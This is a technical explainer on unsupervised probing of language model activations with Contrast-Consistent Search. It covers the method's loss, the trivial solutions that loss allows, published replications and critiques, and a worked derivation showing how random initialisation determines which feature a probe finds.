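# Initialisation effects and trivial solutions in unsupervised probing of language models

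## What is an unsupervised probe, and how is one trained?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and tries to predict something from them, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a statement is true. Researchers usually train probes on examples with known answers. An unsupervised probe is trained without answers, using only the model's internal numbers and some structure in how the researchers chose the texts. They hope this is enough to find what the model represents as true.

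*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the most closely studied method of this kind. Probes that carry no knowledge can score acceptably on the CCS training objective. Training also starts from random numbers, which can determine what the finished probe detects.

### Activations and linear probes

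A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector for each token, called the activation, which typically has thousands of entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the activation as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Some of those additions carry information from one token to another, so the activation at the last token can hold information about the whole text.

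The simplest way to read an activation x is to pick a direction θ, a vector of the same dimension, and compute the dot product θ·x, which measures how far x lies along θ. This works if the model represents the concept as a direction. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that some concepts are represented this way, and counterexamples to the claim that all of them are. Truth seems to be among the better cases. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites eight studies in which truth, correctness or factuality is linearly readable, but also four in which the signal does not carry over cleanly to other datasets, tasks or models.

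The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a linear classifier to every layer of a network and kept its training from affecting the network, so that the classifier only measured how well a flat boundary could separate the classes at that layer. The practice is slightly older. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Linear probes are still a standard baseline, for instance in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where the probe's score for a text is the average of its scores on each token.

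Two points about supervised probes matter for unsupervised ones. First, a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Second, training a linear classifier on labels is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum and the random starting point hardly matters.

### Why leave out the labels?

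Burns and colleagues start from the problem that training can lead a model to output false statements. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat human errors, and one trained to write text that people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect. In both cases the model might still represent the truth internally, because truth is useful for many tasks, and a probe could then recover it without relying on anything the model writes.

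A supervised probe could do this too, but only with correct labels, and the labels come from people. If a model has absorbed a common misconception, labels that contain the same misconception train the probe to reproduce it. Correct labels are also a problem, because they train the probe to match the facts, when the aim was to find out what the model takes the facts to be. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) severely criticise CCS in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, but they accept this point, noting that there is currently no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows, and that labelling is even harder when a system knows things its labellers do not. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, also count it as an advantage of CCS that it does not assume the model's truth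 values agree with human labels.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues pursue the same goal by training the language model itself, rather than a probe, without human supervision. They report results competitive with training on human labels on tasks covering common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness.

### One question through CCS

Take the question "Are cats mammals?", one of a large batch of yes-no questions.

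The first step is to answer a question both ways. This gives a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One is true and the other false, but the probe is trained without being given the correct answer. The answers can also be "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or any other pair of mutually exclusive labels.

Next, the researchers run both texts through the language model and record an activation for each. By default, Burns and colleagues use the last layer's activation at the last token. The language model stays fixed throughout.

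The raw activations have an obvious problem. The easiest difference to find between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which has nothing to do with cats. Mean-centring deals with this. It subtracts from each "Yes" activation the average of all the "Yes" activations in the batch, and from each "No" activation the average of all the "No" ones. To see why this helps, imagine that the activation for "Are cats mammals? Yes" is a sum of three parts: something about cats and mammals, something for ending in "Yes", and something for being true. Every "Yes" text shares the second part, so it sits in the average and the subtraction removes it. The third part survives. In a batch with balanced labels, half of the "Yes" texts are true and half are false, so their truth parts cancel in the average and nothing is there to subtract. (Burns and colleagues balance their datasets.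 They also rescale the activations, but describe this as less essential.)

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the step as removing the most salient difference within the pairs, and points out that CCS then implicitly assumes the next most salient difference is knowledge, though in real activations it may be something else.

The probe itself is one line:

p(x) = sigmoid(θ·x + b)

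Here x is the centred activation, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. p(x) is meant to be the probability that the text is true. The output is called p+ for the "Yes" text and p− for the "No" text. At the start, θ is a random direction of length one, so p+ and p− are not yet meaningful.

Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two terms small, averaged over all the pairs:

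consistency loss = (p+ + p− − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p+, p−)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that assigns 0.5 to everything also has zero consistency loss, so the confidence loss penalises this. Suppose the probe gives the cat pair p+ = 0.9 and p− = 0.2. The consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If the probe gave 0.5 and 0.5 instead, the consistency loss would be zero but the confidence loss would be 0.25.

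Burns and colleagues minimise this loss with a standard gradient-based optimiser over 1,000 passes through the data. They do this from ten random starts and keep the run with the lowest loss.

To answer the question, the method averages p+ and 1 − p−. Both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", but they can differ because training encourages them to agree but doesn't guarantee it. For the cat pair, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the probe puts this question in its "above 0.5" group.

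### The sign choice

The probe's output cannot be read as the answer "Yes", because the training objective does not determine which group is the true one. Reversing the signs of θ and b changes every output p to 1 − p. The cat pair now gets 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is still 0.01. The confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 only because the original formula rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an unmotivated bias and correct it by taking the minimum over p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−. With their version, both probes have a total loss of exactly 0.02, so the loss cannot distinguish the probe that classifies cats as mammals from the one that classifies them as non-mammals.

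Someone therefore has to decide which output means "true". This is the sign choice ("truth-disambiguation" in Farquhar and colleagues). Burns and colleagues use labels to compute the test accuracy both ways round, then keep the higher figure. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that CCS probes learn without supervision but are evaluated with supervised labels. The labels supply only one bit of information per test set, which is very little compared with the thousands of numbers in θ. Still, keeping the higher figure means that the reported accuracy on a test set can never fall below 50%, which is a real advantage for a weak probe.

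Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell, in principle, which group is false without using labels. If the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "cats are reptiles" in different groups, one of the two statements must be false. The combined statement "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" is then also false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This requires the model to handle "and" correctly and the probe to work on such sentences. Their published accuracies rely on the simpler, labelled method.

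The CCS loss is not convex, because a good probe and its mirror image both have a lower loss than the probe halfway between them. That halfway probe has θ = 0 and b = 0, so it outputs 0.5 for every text and has a loss of 0.25. In a convex problem, the point midway between two good solutions cannot be worse than both. CCS therefore lacks the guarantee that makes the random start harmless for an ordinary supervised probe.

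*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) interprets the trained probe's output, p(x), as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. A low loss alone does not justify this interpretation. Jang and colleagues note that such unsupervised objectives do not necessarily identify the variable the researcher intended, and some trivial solutions reach a low loss but are unrelated to the question.

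### Other methods on the same pairs

Besides CCS, Burns and colleagues propose another way to use contrast pairs, the top principal component method (CRC-TPC in the literature). It subtracts the centred "No" activation from the centred "Yes" activation of each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the questions by whether their differences fall above or below zero along that direction. The reasoning is that the two texts of a pair are almost identical except that one is true and one is false, so the largest variation left in the differences should concern truth. The method has no consistency or confidence loss.

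Farquhar and colleagues add two-cluster k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts the same differences into two groups so that each is close to its group's centre. Like CCS, both methods need a sign choice.

For comparison, both teams train a logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, on the activations of each pair with the correct labels. Its accuracy, the supervised ceiling, is roughly the best a linear probe could achieve on these activations. The two teams' ceilings are not quite comparable, since Burns and colleagues measure accuracy on held-out questions and Farquhar and colleagues measure it on the training data, which inflates the result.

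### The 2022 result

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, news topics, entailment between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They used about nine phrasings of each task.

The main comparison was with asking the model directly. In this zero-shot baseline, the model's answer is the label to which it assigns the higher probability. The calibrated version shifts the threshold so that half of the answers fall on each side. This corrects for a model's general bias towards one of the two words and raises accuracy by about 4 points on average.

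| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Supervised ceiling | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

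CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot and 83.7% for the supervised ceiling. These averages cover five models and exclude T0 because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. Most of CCS's lead over zero-shot came from T5, where it was ahead by nearly 13 points, and on RoBERTa it did slightly worse than zero-shot. The top principal component method, which ignores consistency, came within about a point of CCS.

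A second experiment bore more directly on the difference between the information inside a model and its output. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd wrong answers before each question. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seems to have kept tracking the truth as the output became less accurate, but the falsehoods may not have caused the drop. A footnote in the paper reports that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the odd format may have been responsible instead.

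These were striking results for 2022. Guessing scores 50% when labels are balanced, so CCS's 71.2% covered 21 of the roughly 34 points between guessing and the supervised ceiling, without using labels in training. This comparison assumes that a probe that has learned nothing would also score about 50%. Burns and colleagues did not check this with a random probe, which has random weights and skips the training but uses the same pairs, centring and sign choice. Their results therefore don't show how much of the 71.2% came from training and how much almost any direction in those activations would have achieved.

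## Which useless solutions does the training objective allow?

The CCS loss depends only on the two probabilities that a probe gives to each pair. It is low when they add up to one and one of them is near zero. A probe can therefore reach an acceptable loss without carrying any information about the question. Such a probe is a trivial solution, and the crudest ones do not depend on the text.

### The same probability for every text

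A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text minimises the consistency loss, and one that outputs 0 for every text minimises the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues use both losses because each alone has a degenerate solution. They also read the confidence loss as the law of excluded middle, but a probe can minimise that loss by rejecting both a statement and its negation, which the law forbids.

The two terms together still leave a best constant. If every text gets the same probability p, the total loss is

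(2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1

If a probe outputs the same probability p for every input, its loss is (2p − 1)² + p², where the first term is the consistency loss and the second is the confidence loss. The total is 1 at p = 0 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. It reaches its minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4, where the consistency loss is 0.04 and the confidence loss is 0.16. A linear probe produces this output when its weights θ are zero and its bias b is about −0.41. Such a probe can't answer any question, because the average of p+ and 1 − p− is always exactly 0.5.

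The best constant is 0.4 rather than 0.6 because the original confidence loss is biased towards outputs near 0. With the corrected, symmetric version by Farquhar and colleagues, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good, and both still give a loss of 0.2.

| Constant output p | Consistency loss | Original confidence loss | Original total | Symmetric confidence loss | Symmetric total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
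| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Training on centred pairs shouldn't settle at this constant output of 0.4. Suppose θ starts at 0, so that every output is 0.4, and then moves slightly in a direction along which the two texts of some pairs differ. Because the centred activations average to zero, the rises and falls in output balance across the batch, and to a first approximation the consistency loss does not change. The confidence loss counts only the smaller output of each pair, and these smaller outputs are now below 0.4 on average, so the total loss falls. The constant solution is mainly useful as a baseline, since a probe with a loss above 0.2 does worse than one that ignores its input.

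### The same answer to every question

Another trivial solution depends on the text, but only on its last word. Take a probe that outputs 1 for every text ending in "Yes" and 0 for every text ending in "No". Each pair then has p+ = 1 and p− = 0, so the consistency loss and the confidence loss are both zero. The probe answers "Yes" to every question, which is right half the time on a balanced dataset, and its loss is as good as that of a probe that answers every question correctly. (A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe only gets arbitrarily close to zero loss.)

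Mean-centring blocks this solution for a linear probe. The probe gives each text a score, θ·x + b, and its output is above 0.5 when the score is positive. After centring, the "Yes" activations average to the zero vector, and so do the "No" activations, so the scores in each group average to b. To answer "Yes" to everything, the probe would need a positive score for every "Yes" text and a negative score for every "No" text, which would require b to be both positive and negative.

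The proof concerns averages, so it does not rule out a similar solution. A linear probe could still put most of the "Yes" texts slightly above 0.5 if a few of them fell far below it. A nonlinear probe has more freedom. For example, the "Yes" activations might form a disc and the "No" activations a ring around it. Both would have the same centre, so no straight line could separate them, but a curved boundary could.

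Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran into this problem. They applied CCS to LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, using pairs made of a simple statement and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The statements came from two datasets, one of scientific facts and one about companies. They tried a variety of methods and settings, and the probes consistently reached a low loss, but accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. The detailed figures they give are for a probe with one hidden layer of 100 neurons:

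| Layer (of 60) | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

About half of the plain statements are true, as are about half of the negated ones, so a probe that tracked truth would average about 0.5 on both. At layers 60 and 56 the probes had instead learned to detect negation, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had centred the two groups separately and rescaled them. The layer 52 probe behaved differently. Its loss was only 0.013, so most of its outputs must be near 0 or 1, and averages of 0.389 and 0.601 therefore mean that it confidently classified some plain statements as true and others as false. It had separated the statements by some feature, but its accuracy was no better than chance.

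Low accuracy could also mean that the model doesn't represent the truth of negated statements in a way a probe can read. Levinstein and Herrmann do not report how well a supervised probe could do on these pairs, and their supervised probes, trained on other datasets that included some negations, reached at most 63% accuracy on negated statements. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that CCS misses truth when the model represents it, but much better evidence that a probe can have a low loss without having found truth.

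The first version of the paper included the general claim that centring had failed to hide the negation. The journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), limits this claim to probes with a hidden layer. A footnote credits Daniel Filan with pointing out that the linear probes could not separate plain from negated statements after centring, as expected from the proof above. But the linear probes found low-loss directions that were uncorrelated with truth, so there must be other trivial solutions that centring does not block.

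### Any way of sorting the questions

Farquhar and colleagues proved, in the first of two theorems, that any yes-no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, gives a probe with the best possible loss.

Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for instance 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. Define a probe by

p+ = h and p− = 1 − h

The consistency loss is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because h is either 0 or 1 and so one of the two outputs is 0. The averaged prediction is (p+ + 1 − p−)/2 = (h + h)/2 = h, so the probe sorts the questions exactly as the rule does.

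"Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are bats birds?" has 12. The letter-counting probe gives both pairs p+ = 1 and p− = 0, which means "Yes" for both. An accurate probe would give the bats pair 0 and 1 instead. Both probes have a loss of zero on every question, so more data would not distinguish them.

The first theorem concerns perfect probes, whose outputs are all 0 or 1. The second shows that for any probe p and any labelling g of the questions, there is another probe with exactly the same loss as p whose answers are g. This probe keeps the outputs of p on questions where the answers of p agree with g, and replaces p+ with 1 − p+ and p− with 1 − p− where they disagree.

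Three short checks show that this works:

- The consistency loss of a changed pair is ((1 − p+) + (1 − p−) − 1)² = (1 − p+ − p−)², which is the same as before.
- The symmetric confidence loss uses the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−. The change swaps these four numbers around, so the smallest is the same.
- The averaged prediction for a changed pair turns into one minus its old value, so the answer flips, as intended.

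The theorem requires the symmetric loss because flipping the outputs would change the original confidence loss. The published proof also omits a small exception. If the averaged prediction is exactly 0.5, one minus that value is still 0.5, so the answer does not flip. This makes little difference in practice, but it means the constant solution, which assigns 0.5 to every question, cannot serve as the starting probe.

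The sign choice flips either all the labels or none, so it only decides between a labelling and its exact opposite. Here one can flip the labels of any subset of the questions. A training set of 600 questions has 2^600 possible labellings, and given any probe without ties, there is a probe for each labelling that does equally well on the training objective.

Levinstein and Herrmann reach a similar conclusion from probability theory. The probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to one. This includes "cats are mammals, and most people believe it", whose negation is "cats are not mammals, or most people don't believe they are". A probe could therefore track "true and commonly believed" and be perfectly consistent. They add that testing all the axioms of probability, rather than just this one, would exclude some such properties but would not come close to isolating truth.

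Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by claiming that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. The theorems show that the loss itself gives no reason to believe this. If CCS finds truth, it must be because of which features the activations contain and which of them training favours.

### Can a linear probe express these solutions?

Farquhar and colleagues prove only that these probes exist as mathematical functions. They note that a linear probe may be unable to express these functions, and that training may not find them even if the probe can express them. They attribute the choice between solutions to inductive biases, which are preferences that come from things like the prompt, the optimiser and the language model. In a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that the burden of proof should be on those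 who expect linear probes to find knowledge, since nobody has shown that these probes should find knowledge and not many other things as well.

The restriction to linear probes does matter. Both texts of a pair contain the same question, so if the model had a direction for "even number of letters", a probe along it would give both texts a high output whenever the number was even, and the consistency loss would be close to 1. The letter-counting probe needs a different direction, one that is high when the answer matches the feature, as with "Yes" after an even question or "No" after an odd one. Truth has the same form, because a text is true when its answer matches the correct answer. However, representing truth is obviously useful to a language model, while representing whether the answer matches the parity of the letter count has no obvious use.

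A commenter on the forum post raised this objection. The reply was that language models do represent such matches linearly, even for irrelevant features. Suppose a model stores two yes-no features in two directions, and whether they differ in a third. Any logical function of the two features is then a linear function of those three values plus a constant, which would be useful for later computation. Centring removes the direction for the last word but leaves the direction for the match. The value along that direction is high for about half of the "Yes" texts and low for the other half, as it is for truth. The evidence offered was that this pattern appears in plots of the activations from the experiments with distracting words. That supports the claim for a prominent feature, such as a random word at the end of the prompt, but hardly for every feature one could define.

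A linear probe can also fit an arbitrary labelling that the model does not represent. The counting argument for this is not from Farquhar and colleagues. Suppose we have N centred pairs whose 2N activations are in general position, meaning that the only linear relations among them are the two that centring creates, namely that the "Yes" activations sum to zero and so do the "No" activations. The activations then span 2N − 2 dimensions. If each activation has at least 2N − 2 entries, then for any choice of scores in which the "Yes" scores and the "No" scores each sum to zero, some θ produces those scores.

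Now choose any labelling in which k of the N questions get the label "Yes" and the others get "No", with at least one of each. Set b = 0 and assign the scores as follows, where c is a positive number:

- For a question labelled "Yes", the "Yes" text scores c(N − k).
- For a question labelled "No", the "Yes" text scores −ck.
- Every "No" text scores the opposite of its partner.

The "Yes" scores sum to k·c(N − k) − (N − k)·ck = 0, so the "No" scores also sum to zero, and some θ produces them all. Opposite scores give probabilities that add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero. As c grows, the outputs approach 0 and 1 and the confidence loss approaches zero. The probe can therefore fit the labelling with an arbitrarily small loss. The only labellings it cannot fit are the two that give every question the same answer, which centring blocks.

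Burns and colleagues train on about nine phrasings of each question at once, which makes roughly 5,400 pairs, too many for the argument to apply. With one phrasing, their usual training set would have 600 pairs and would need 1,198 dimensions, fewer than the 4,096 in GPT-J's activations. The argument is therefore more relevant to Farquhar and colleagues, who use one phrasing, and to small datasets generally. Schouten and Bloem point out that there can easily be fewer samples than dimensions.

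Even where the argument applies, it has two limits. The activations may barely vary along some of the required directions, so θ would have to be very large, and 1,000 steps of training may not be enough to make it that large. There is also no reason to expect a probe that fits an arbitrary labelling of the training questions to have a low loss on new ones.

### High accuracy with a high loss

The second limit is a reason to measure the loss on held-out questions, but Burns and colleagues do not report that loss. Their histogram for UnifiedQA on COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects, shows confident, well-separated outputs, but these are for the questions the probe was trained on.

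A replication on UnifiedQA and GPT-J measured the loss on test questions, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. The trained probe's test loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every input, yet its accuracy was still high.

This is possible because the loss depends on both outputs of a pair, while the answer depends only on which is larger. The averaged prediction, (p+ + 1 − p−)/2, is above 0.5 exactly when p+ is greater than p−. Suppose a probe gives the cat pair p+ = 0.99 and p− = 0.90, assigning a high probability to both "cats are mammals" and its negation. The consistency loss is 0.89² ≈ 0.79 and the original confidence loss is 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 1.60, compared with 0.2 for the best constant. But the averaged prediction is 0.545, so the answer is still "Yes". If one pair in eight were like this and the rest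 were perfect, the average loss would also be 0.2, but the accuracy would be 100%.

The replication found many pairs of this kind. The probe often classified both texts as true or both as false, which puts the averaged prediction near 0.5, but it usually gave the right answer a higher probability. This pattern was weaker on the training questions, so the probable cause is overfitting, meaning that the probe had learned details of those questions that did not carry over to new ones. Training normally includes weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. Without it, the test loss got much worse and the accuracy fell somewhat.

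These probes had clearly found something related to the answers, so they were not trivial solutions. But their probabilities for a statement and its negation often did not add up to one, although this consistency was supposed to identify truth. Together with Levinstein and Herrmann's results, this makes the loss a poor guide to accuracy. A probe can have a very low loss and be no better than guessing, or it can be right most of the time despite having a higher loss than a probe that always gives the same probability.

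### What the confidence loss does besides blocking 0.5

If consistency does not explain CCS's accuracy, the confidence loss may do more than prevent the solution p = 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tested this by training probes on one loss term at a time, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, the symmetric confidence loss and five datasets on which ordinary CCS works well.

Schouten and Bloem also tried to block p = 0.5 in other ways. A probe without the bias term b outputs 0.5 for every text when θ·x is zero for every text. This happens if θ is zero, or if θ lies in the null space of the data, the set of directions along which none of the training activations has any component. They ruled out the first case by fixing the length of θ at one, and the second by removing the null space from the activations before training. If the confidence loss only served to block 0.5, these two changes should be able to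 replace it.

| Average accuracy (%) | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, with both alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

Training on the confidence term alone kept accuracy between 81% and 100%, while training on the consistency term alone reduced it to between 60% and 70%. The alterations did not restore the lost accuracy, whether Schouten and Bloem applied them separately or together. Full CCS was as accurate with both alterations as without them, so the alterations themselves were not harmful.

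A probe's outputs can all be very close to 0.5 without reaching it. Activations vary only slightly along many directions. If θ has length one and points along such a direction, every θ·x is small, every output is near 0.5, and the two outputs of a pair add up to almost exactly one. The consistency loss is then tiny, but only because the activations barely vary along that direction. Removing the null space eliminates only the directions with no variation, so these directions remain.

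The confidence loss excludes solutions whose outputs stay near 0.5, because it is low only when outputs are near 0 or 1. This requires θ·x to be large in size, so a θ of fixed length must point along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem checked this on IMDB by measuring how far the learned θ lay within the first few principal components, the directions of greatest variance. With the consistency loss alone, θ had almost no component in these directions. Adding the confidence loss increased the share, and with the confidence loss alone, the average cosine similarity between θ and the first principal component was above 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction.

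These directions make accurate probes partly because of how researchers build contrast pairs. After centring, truth is often among the largest remaining sources of variation, which would also explain why the top principal component method did nearly as well as CCS in 2022.

Schouten and Bloem's confidence-only probes succeeded without a bias term b. Because their inputs are also centred, their scores always average zero, so they cannot reach the degenerate solution of the confidence loss, which is to output 0 for every text. Confidence alone might do much worse in a probe with a b, such as the original CCS probe.

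The preference for confident outputs also affects what the probabilities mean. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair. These add up to one, but the confidence loss is 0.16, and changing the outputs to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces it to 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values even if the model is undecided. They conclude that a CCS probe could at best show which statements a model takes to be true, but not how sure it is.

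Schouten and Bloem argue that the right target is relative consistency, meaning that the sum of the two scores in a pair should be small compared with the scores themselves. They express this as an eigenvalue problem, which needs no random initialisation. The confidence loss achieves something similar indirectly, by steering training away from directions where all the scores are small. But it also favours high-variance directions, even when the difference the pairs were designed to isolate is not among the most salient.

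## How do the starting values steer training?

Many probes can reach the same CCS loss, so the loss alone does not determine which one training finds. The result also depends heavily on the starting values, as a short calculation shows. The calculation does not come from a published paper, but it needs only the definitions already given.

### What the first steps do

Suppose that θ and b are small, so that every score z = θ·x + b is close to zero. The sigmoid is then almost a straight line:

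sigmoid(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4

At z = 1 the line gives 0.75 and the sigmoid gives 0.73. At z = 2 they give 1 and 0.88, so the approximation is already poor.

Let z+ and z− be the scores of the two texts in a pair, and let d = x+ − x− be the difference between their activations. The consistency loss becomes (z+ + z−)²/16. This is the square of a small number, so it hardly matters at first. The confidence loss becomes roughly 1/4 + s/4, where s is the smaller of the two scores. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them, so

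s = b + θ·(x+ + x−)/2 − |θ·d|/2

Averaged over the batch, the middle term vanishes because the activations are centred. This leaves

average loss ≈ 1/4 + b/4 − (1/8)·mean|θ·d|

Training therefore lowers b, which pulls both probabilities down, and increases mean|θ·d|, which pushes the two probabilities of each pair apart. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

(η/8)·mean(sign(θ·d)·d)

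The sign of θ·d is the probe's current answer, +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". The step adds the differences for questions the probe labels "Yes" and subtracts those for questions it labels "No". Whether the random start gives "Yes" or "No" for "Are cats mammals?", that pair's contribution to the step strengthens the answer.

Because the centred differences average to zero, the step always points from the average difference among the questions the probe answers "No" to the average among those it answers "Yes". A common supervised probe computes its direction the same way, but from correct labels instead of the random guesses that CCS starts with.

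The guesses can change during training. Each step uses all the questions together, so a question whose difference resembles those of many questions with the opposite answer will eventually switch. Early training therefore strengthens a more consistent version of the initial division.

This also fits the loss-term experiments of Schouten and Bloem, in which confidence mattered more than consistency. When the weights are near zero, only the confidence term matters. With consistency alone, a probe with small weights already has a loss close to zero, and nothing in the loss pushes it to divide the examples more sharply. The probe probably stays close to its random start, which may be why its accuracy was so much lower.

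The symmetric loss of Farquhar and colleagues gives a slightly different result:

average loss ≈ 1/4 − (1/8)·mean|θ·d| − (1/8)·mean|2b + θ·(x+ + x−)|

Here b has no preferred direction. The last term rewards inconsistency, since it grows when both texts of a pair score high or both score low. The consistency loss stops this once the sum of the two scores reaches a magnitude somewhat below 1, so the effect matters only when the starting values are very small.

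### The link to L1 principal components

Ordinary principal component analysis finds the unit vector θ that maximises the mean of (θ·d)². The L1 version maximises the mean of |θ·d| instead, which CCS also increases at first.

A simple fixed-point algorithm for the L1 version starts from some θ of length one, computes g = mean(sign(θ·d)·d), replaces θ with g/|g|, and repeats until the signs stop changing. No round lowers the objective, mean|θ·d|. The new direction scores at least |g|, because keeping the old signs would give |g|, and |g| is at least θ·g, which equals the old score. The algorithm stops because there are finitely many sign patterns, but it may stop at a local optimum, and the starting θ determines which one.

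CCS adds a small multiple of g to θ, whereas the algorithm replaces θ altogether. CCS also lets θ grow, and once the scores are large, the sigmoid's curvature and the consistency loss affect the updates. The two procedures therefore increase the same objective only at the beginning of training.

The shape of the data determines whether the hill has several peaks. If the differences form a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, g is proportional to the covariance matrix times θ. Repeating that multiplication is power iteration, a standard way to compute the top principal component, so almost every start leads to the same direction up to sign. Separate clusters can create more peaks. A dataset with one dominant source of variation should therefore give similar probes from most starts, while one with two clear yes-no features may not. The second case resembles the experiment in which Farquhar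 and colleagues added a random word to each prompt and different seeds produced different outcomes.

### Two features and two starts

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. The first records whether the text is true, and the second records whether the answer matches an irrelevant feature of the question, such as a random word in the prompt. Each pair consists of the activations d/2 and −d/2, where the difference d is (±2, ±3) and all four sign combinations are equally common. The irrelevant feature is more prominent than truth because the two activations differ by 3 in its dimension and by only 2 in the truth dimension.

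Start A has θ = (0.08, 0.04) and start B has θ = (0.04, 0.08). Both have b = 0.

| Difference d | θ·d from start A | Answer from A | θ·d from start B | Answer from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0.28 | Yes | 0.32 | Yes |
| (2, −3) | 0.04 | Yes | −0.16 | No |
| (−2, 3) | −0.04 | No | 0.16 | Yes |
| (−2, −3) | −0.28 | No | −0.32 | No |

From start A, the answers follow the first coordinate, though only barely in the two middle rows. The average of sign(θ·d)·d is (2, 0), so a step with learning rate 0.1 moves θ to (0.105, 0.04). From start B, the average is (0, 3), and the same step moves θ to (0.04, 0.1175). Each step leaves the weight on the other feature unchanged. Training from A produces a truth probe, while training from B produces a detector of the irrelevant feature.

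The full loss gives the same outcome as the approximation. Each further increase in |θ·d| lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the pairs with the smallest |θ·d| contribute most to the gradient. These are the pairs on which the two features disagree, and they push down the smaller of the two features' weights. Neither probe ever switches to the other feature, and the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero for both.

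In this example, training ends on the truth feature when the starting direction satisfies 2|θ₁| > 3|θ₂|, which happens for about 37% of random directions. The top principal component method would always select the irrelevant feature, because its variance is 9 and the truth feature's is 4. In CCS, greater salience makes a feature more likely to be found but does not guarantee it.

Keeping the lowest-loss run of ten, as Burns and colleagues do, would make things worse here. More than 99.9% of the time, at least one of the ten runs would find the irrelevant feature. After equally long training, that run would normally have a lower loss because the irrelevant feature's differences are larger, so the reported result would be very stable but almost always wrong.

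The example shows that two starts can end on different features, but the 37% doesn't measure how often this happens in a real model. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a random start has only a small component along any one feature.

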